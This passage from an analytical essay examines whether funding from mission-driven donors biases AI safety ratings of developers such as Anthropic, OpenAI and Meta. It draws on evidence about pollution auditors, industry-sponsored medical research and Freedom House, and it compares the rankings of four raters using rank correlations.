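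Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without funding in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant in 2025. Comparing Anthropic's scores before and after that recommendation would not reliably show whether funding affected them, because Stein-Perlman also rebuilt the scorecard in 2025 and a change could have come from the new criteria.

The strongest evidence on payment comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the trial, in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the regulator assigned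 auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The new system also led plants to cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

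The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect was due to central payment and how much to random assignment, repeat measurements or bonuses. AI raters already have some of these safeguards, since no developer chooses or pays them, but they have nothing like the repeat measurements. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and find out whether the auditor lied, but nobody can yet measure how safe a developer is and compare the result with its grade. The closest substitute is for an outsider to score the same documents again.

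*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) applies the idea of central payment to AI. It proposes a fund administrator that would collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones. The administrator would have its own governance and would not receive the evaluators' findings, because seeing them might threaten its impartiality. Philanthropists could fund raters in the same way. A donor would pay into the pool for several years, and the administrator would pay SaferAI for publishing its ratings on time, regardless of which developer ranked first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process is less strict, since its recommenders can read a rater's latest grades before deciding how much money the rater should get, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

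Medicine has the most evidence. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. The papers compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). At the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

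Poor technique doesn't explain the difference. The reviewers found sponsored studies no worse on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A company can still favor its own product in a well-run trial by choosing a weak rival drug for comparison or measuring the outcome on which its product does best. Some of the difference may also arise without bias, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

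In AI ratings, the counterparts to both explanations are the rater's choice of indicators and the donor's choice of which rater to fund. But the size of the effect in drug trials doesn't apply to AI ratings, because a drug company earns money from a favourable trial, while a donor who fears AI doesn't sell a product that benefits when Meta gets a low grade.

### When the payer has a cause

Evidence about donors with a mission is much thinner. Nonprofit funding in general looks better than company funding. *Reported Outcomes in Major Cardiovascular Clinical Trials* (Ridker and Torres, 2006) found that 67% of heart trials paid for only by companies favoured the newer treatment, compared with 49% of those paid for only by nonprofits. But nonprofits that fund heart research usually don't care which treatment wins, so the comparison may not hold for FLI, which cares whether the public thinks AI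 companies can regulate themselves.

Cope and Allison's *White Hat Bias* (2010) takes its title from their term for distorting information to serve seemingly righteous ends. They checked how later papers had cited two studies of sugary drinks and body weight, and found that more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on these drinks reduces weight. Two studies on one subject are a small sample, and Cope and Allison had received money from food and drink companies. They also didn't compare authors by funding, so their result is about the effect of believing in a cause and doesn't show whether donors had any influence.

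Still, anyone can look for this kind of error in an AI rating by tracing a claim, such as the FLI reviewers' criticism of OpenAI over SB 53, back to its source. One doubtful claim proves little, but if a reader checked 50 claims and nearly all the errors made companies look worse, that would be evidence of bias.

The closest parallel to the AI raters is probably Freedom House, an American nonprofit that promotes democracy and scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. It has long received much of its money from the US government. *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (Steiner, 2016) found that Freedom House scored countries friendly to the US more favorably than other democracy indices did, most clearly in the years before 1988. The evidence for later years was weaker and less consistent.

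So a nonprofit rater's scores can favour its funder's allies or investments even when the funder itself isn't rated. The worry is that ratings of Anthropic are biased in this way, because Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz backed the company. Steiner's comparison can't separate the effect of government money from the effect of employing staff who shared much of the government's outlook. The later results also suggest that such a bias can fade while the funding continues.

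### Comparing four AI raters

Steiner's method of checking one rater against others also works for AI, but with far fewer cases. Freedom House has scored most of the world's countries for decades, whereas only five developers appear in all four AI ratings worth comparing.

The fourth rating, besides those of FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, such as whether a company reveals the main sources of its training data or the energy it used. Two team members scored each item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The team then sent the results to the companies, whose replies raised the average score by almost ten points.

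Mid-2025 is the best time for a comparison. AI Lab Watch (2025) was up to date as of 13 July, and FLI and SaferAI both published on 17 July. Stanford's index came out in December, but the team had collected most of its evidence by the summer. Aigazine reported most of Stanford's company totals, and they average 40.69 when combined with xAI's 14, matching the figure that Wan and colleagues give. Each company's place among the five is in brackets:

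| Company | FLI (points out of 4.3) | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Stanford (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1) | 35% (1) | 27% (1) | 46 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | 35 (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | 41 (2) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4) | 18% (5) | 3% (5) | 14 (5) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5) | 22% (3) | 5% (4) | 31 (4) |

Stanford scores Google as a whole, including DeepMind.

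A rank correlation measures how closely two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n companies, and D as the sum of the squared differences between their places, Spearman's version is:

r = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

FLI and SaferAI put Google DeepMind and xAI one place apart and Meta two places apart, so D is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. With five companies, r is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. The six possible pairs come out as follows:

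| Pair of raters | Both linked to Tallinn? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | Yes | 0.70 |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | Yes | 0.80 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | Yes | 0.70 |
| FLI and Stanford | No | 0.80 |
| SaferAI and Stanford | No | 0.70 |
| AI Lab Watch and Stanford | No | 1.00 |

The first three raters, all linked to Tallinn, agree with one another less than they agree with Stanford. The average correlation is 0.73 among the three and 0.83 between them and Stanford. If a shared donor were pulling them towards the same ranking, the reverse should be true. The only perfect match is between a project run by one man who fears an existential catastrophe and an academic index that covers water use and copyright licences.

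These correlations are fragile because they cover only five companies. Of the 120 ways to rank five companies, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.70 with any given ranking, so two raters ranking at random would agree that closely about 12% of the time. Small changes in scores can also shift the correlations. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind three percentage points higher, DeepMind would have overtaken Meta, and all three of SaferAI's correlations would have risen to 0.90.

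Adding a company can change the correlations as much. DeepSeek also appears in every rating except SaferAI's. Including it lowers AI Lab Watch's correlation with Stanford from a perfect 1 to 0.83 and raises its correlation with FLI to 0.89, so Stanford's supposed advantage disappears. Amazon appears in Stanford's index and in the later SaferAI paper by Stelling and colleagues. Including it lowers the correlation between those two raters from 0.70 to 0.54.

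SaferAI's unusual placing of Meta seems to result more from its method than from its funding. In its first edition, published in October 2024, SaferAI assessed all of a company's public documents, including research papers, and Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's, according to Semafor. By July 2025 SaferAI was assessing only safety frameworks, and Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind. Meta had also improved its documents, so the change of method may not explain the whole reversal.

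### Anthropic's first place

All four raters put Anthropic first among these five companies. Stanford's result is the most useful for judging the suspicion that friendly donors put it there. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI disclosed except the rules of a reward program for reporting AI flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic ranked first even though it sent the Stanford team no report of its own. Google, OpenAI and Meta each sent one, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

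Anthropic ranks first among the five for openness, but not overall. Its score of 46 is well below those of three business software suppliers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). None of the three appears in FLI's index, which is meant to cover developers of the most capable models.

Stanford's index also has ties to AI developers. One of its authors, Kevin Klyman, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this, say that the scores were final before he left, and report that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to look for information about six companies, including Anthropic, and people checked what it found. Percy Liang, another author, received research grants from FLI in 2015 and from Open Philanthropy in 2017, so even this rater has some connection to these donors.

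None of these ties obviously explains the result. A scorer hoping for a job at Google had no reason to put Anthropic ahead of it, and two old research grants are a weak motive for favouring a company that didn't exist when Liang received them.

### Shared evidence

Agreement between the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI counts for less because FLI borrows from SaferAI, though it borrowed more in 2025 than it does now. FLI stated in its July 2025 edition that its safety frameworks domain "imports SaferAI's in-depth assessment", and credited SaferAI with the analysis.

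The 2025 grades fit that description. FLI gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their frameworks and the other three companies a D+, as a reader might by converting SaferAI's percentages into rough letter grades. But frameworks make up only a sixth of FLI's overall score, and the gaps between companies were large that year. Without the frameworks grades, FLI would have ranked the five companies in the same order, so the correlation of 0.70 between the two raters would not have changed.

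FLI uses AI Lab Watch's tally of safety research in only one of the four indicators in its existential safety domain. In its current harms domain, FLI uses two safety benchmarks from the Stanford center behind the transparency index. Those benchmarks measure how models behave, while the transparency index measures what companies disclose, so this overlap can do little to make FLI's ranking agree with the transparency index.

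The bigger common source is the companies' own publications, which all four raters depend on. A developer that publishes a great deal gives every rater more to reward. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in 2025 that it is difficult to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor implementation". Stanford's index isn't designed to measure safety, yet it ranks the five companies in almost the same order as FLI does. This may be because careful companies are also open ones, or because a safety grade partly measures how much a company writes down.

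### The latest rankings

Stanford's December 2025 index overlaps with more of FLI's recent editions, because both now cover Alibaba, and FLI added Mistral in 2026. FLI's Winter 2025 edition appeared in the same month as Stanford's index. The table gives each company's place among those that both raters cover, leaving out Z.ai, which did not respond to Stanford's invitation to take part:

| Company | FLI, Winter 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | Stanford, December 2025 |
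|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 8 | 7 |

The correlation between FLI's grades and Stanford's is 0.71 for the Winter 2025 edition, across the seven companies graded by both, and 0.79 for July 2026, across eight. Nearly all of this agreement comes from both placing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the rest. Among the other companies, the correlation is −0.40 in Winter 2025, with four companies, and 0.20 in July 2026, with five.

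Part of the reason is that the companies near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's ranking were very close. In Winter 2025 it gave xAI, Meta and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-. A slightly more generous reviewer could have changed their order.

xAI's placings probably also depend on whether it cooperated. It sent Stanford no report and tied with Midjourney for last place among all 13 companies, while its fall in FLI's index came in the first edition whose survey it didn't answer.

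SaferAI's 2025 paper and FLI's July 2026 index rank the five companies they share similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Only Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. But the two ratings cover different documents. In SaferAI's paper, Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and FLI's reviewers criticized the new one for weakening the company's commitment to pause.

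Mistral, which has complained that FLI's method penalizes open-source developers, came eleventh of 13 on Stanford's index, with 18 points, down 37 from the year before. Stanford gives credit for releasing a model's weights, and developers of open models tended to score higher. But the Stanford team scored Mistral Medium 3, which the company had not released openly, so Mistral got no credit for the openness of its other models. It also didn't send a report. Mistral therefore did nearly as badly on a rating built around disclosure as it did with FLI's panel, for reasons that had little to do with fear of superintelligence.
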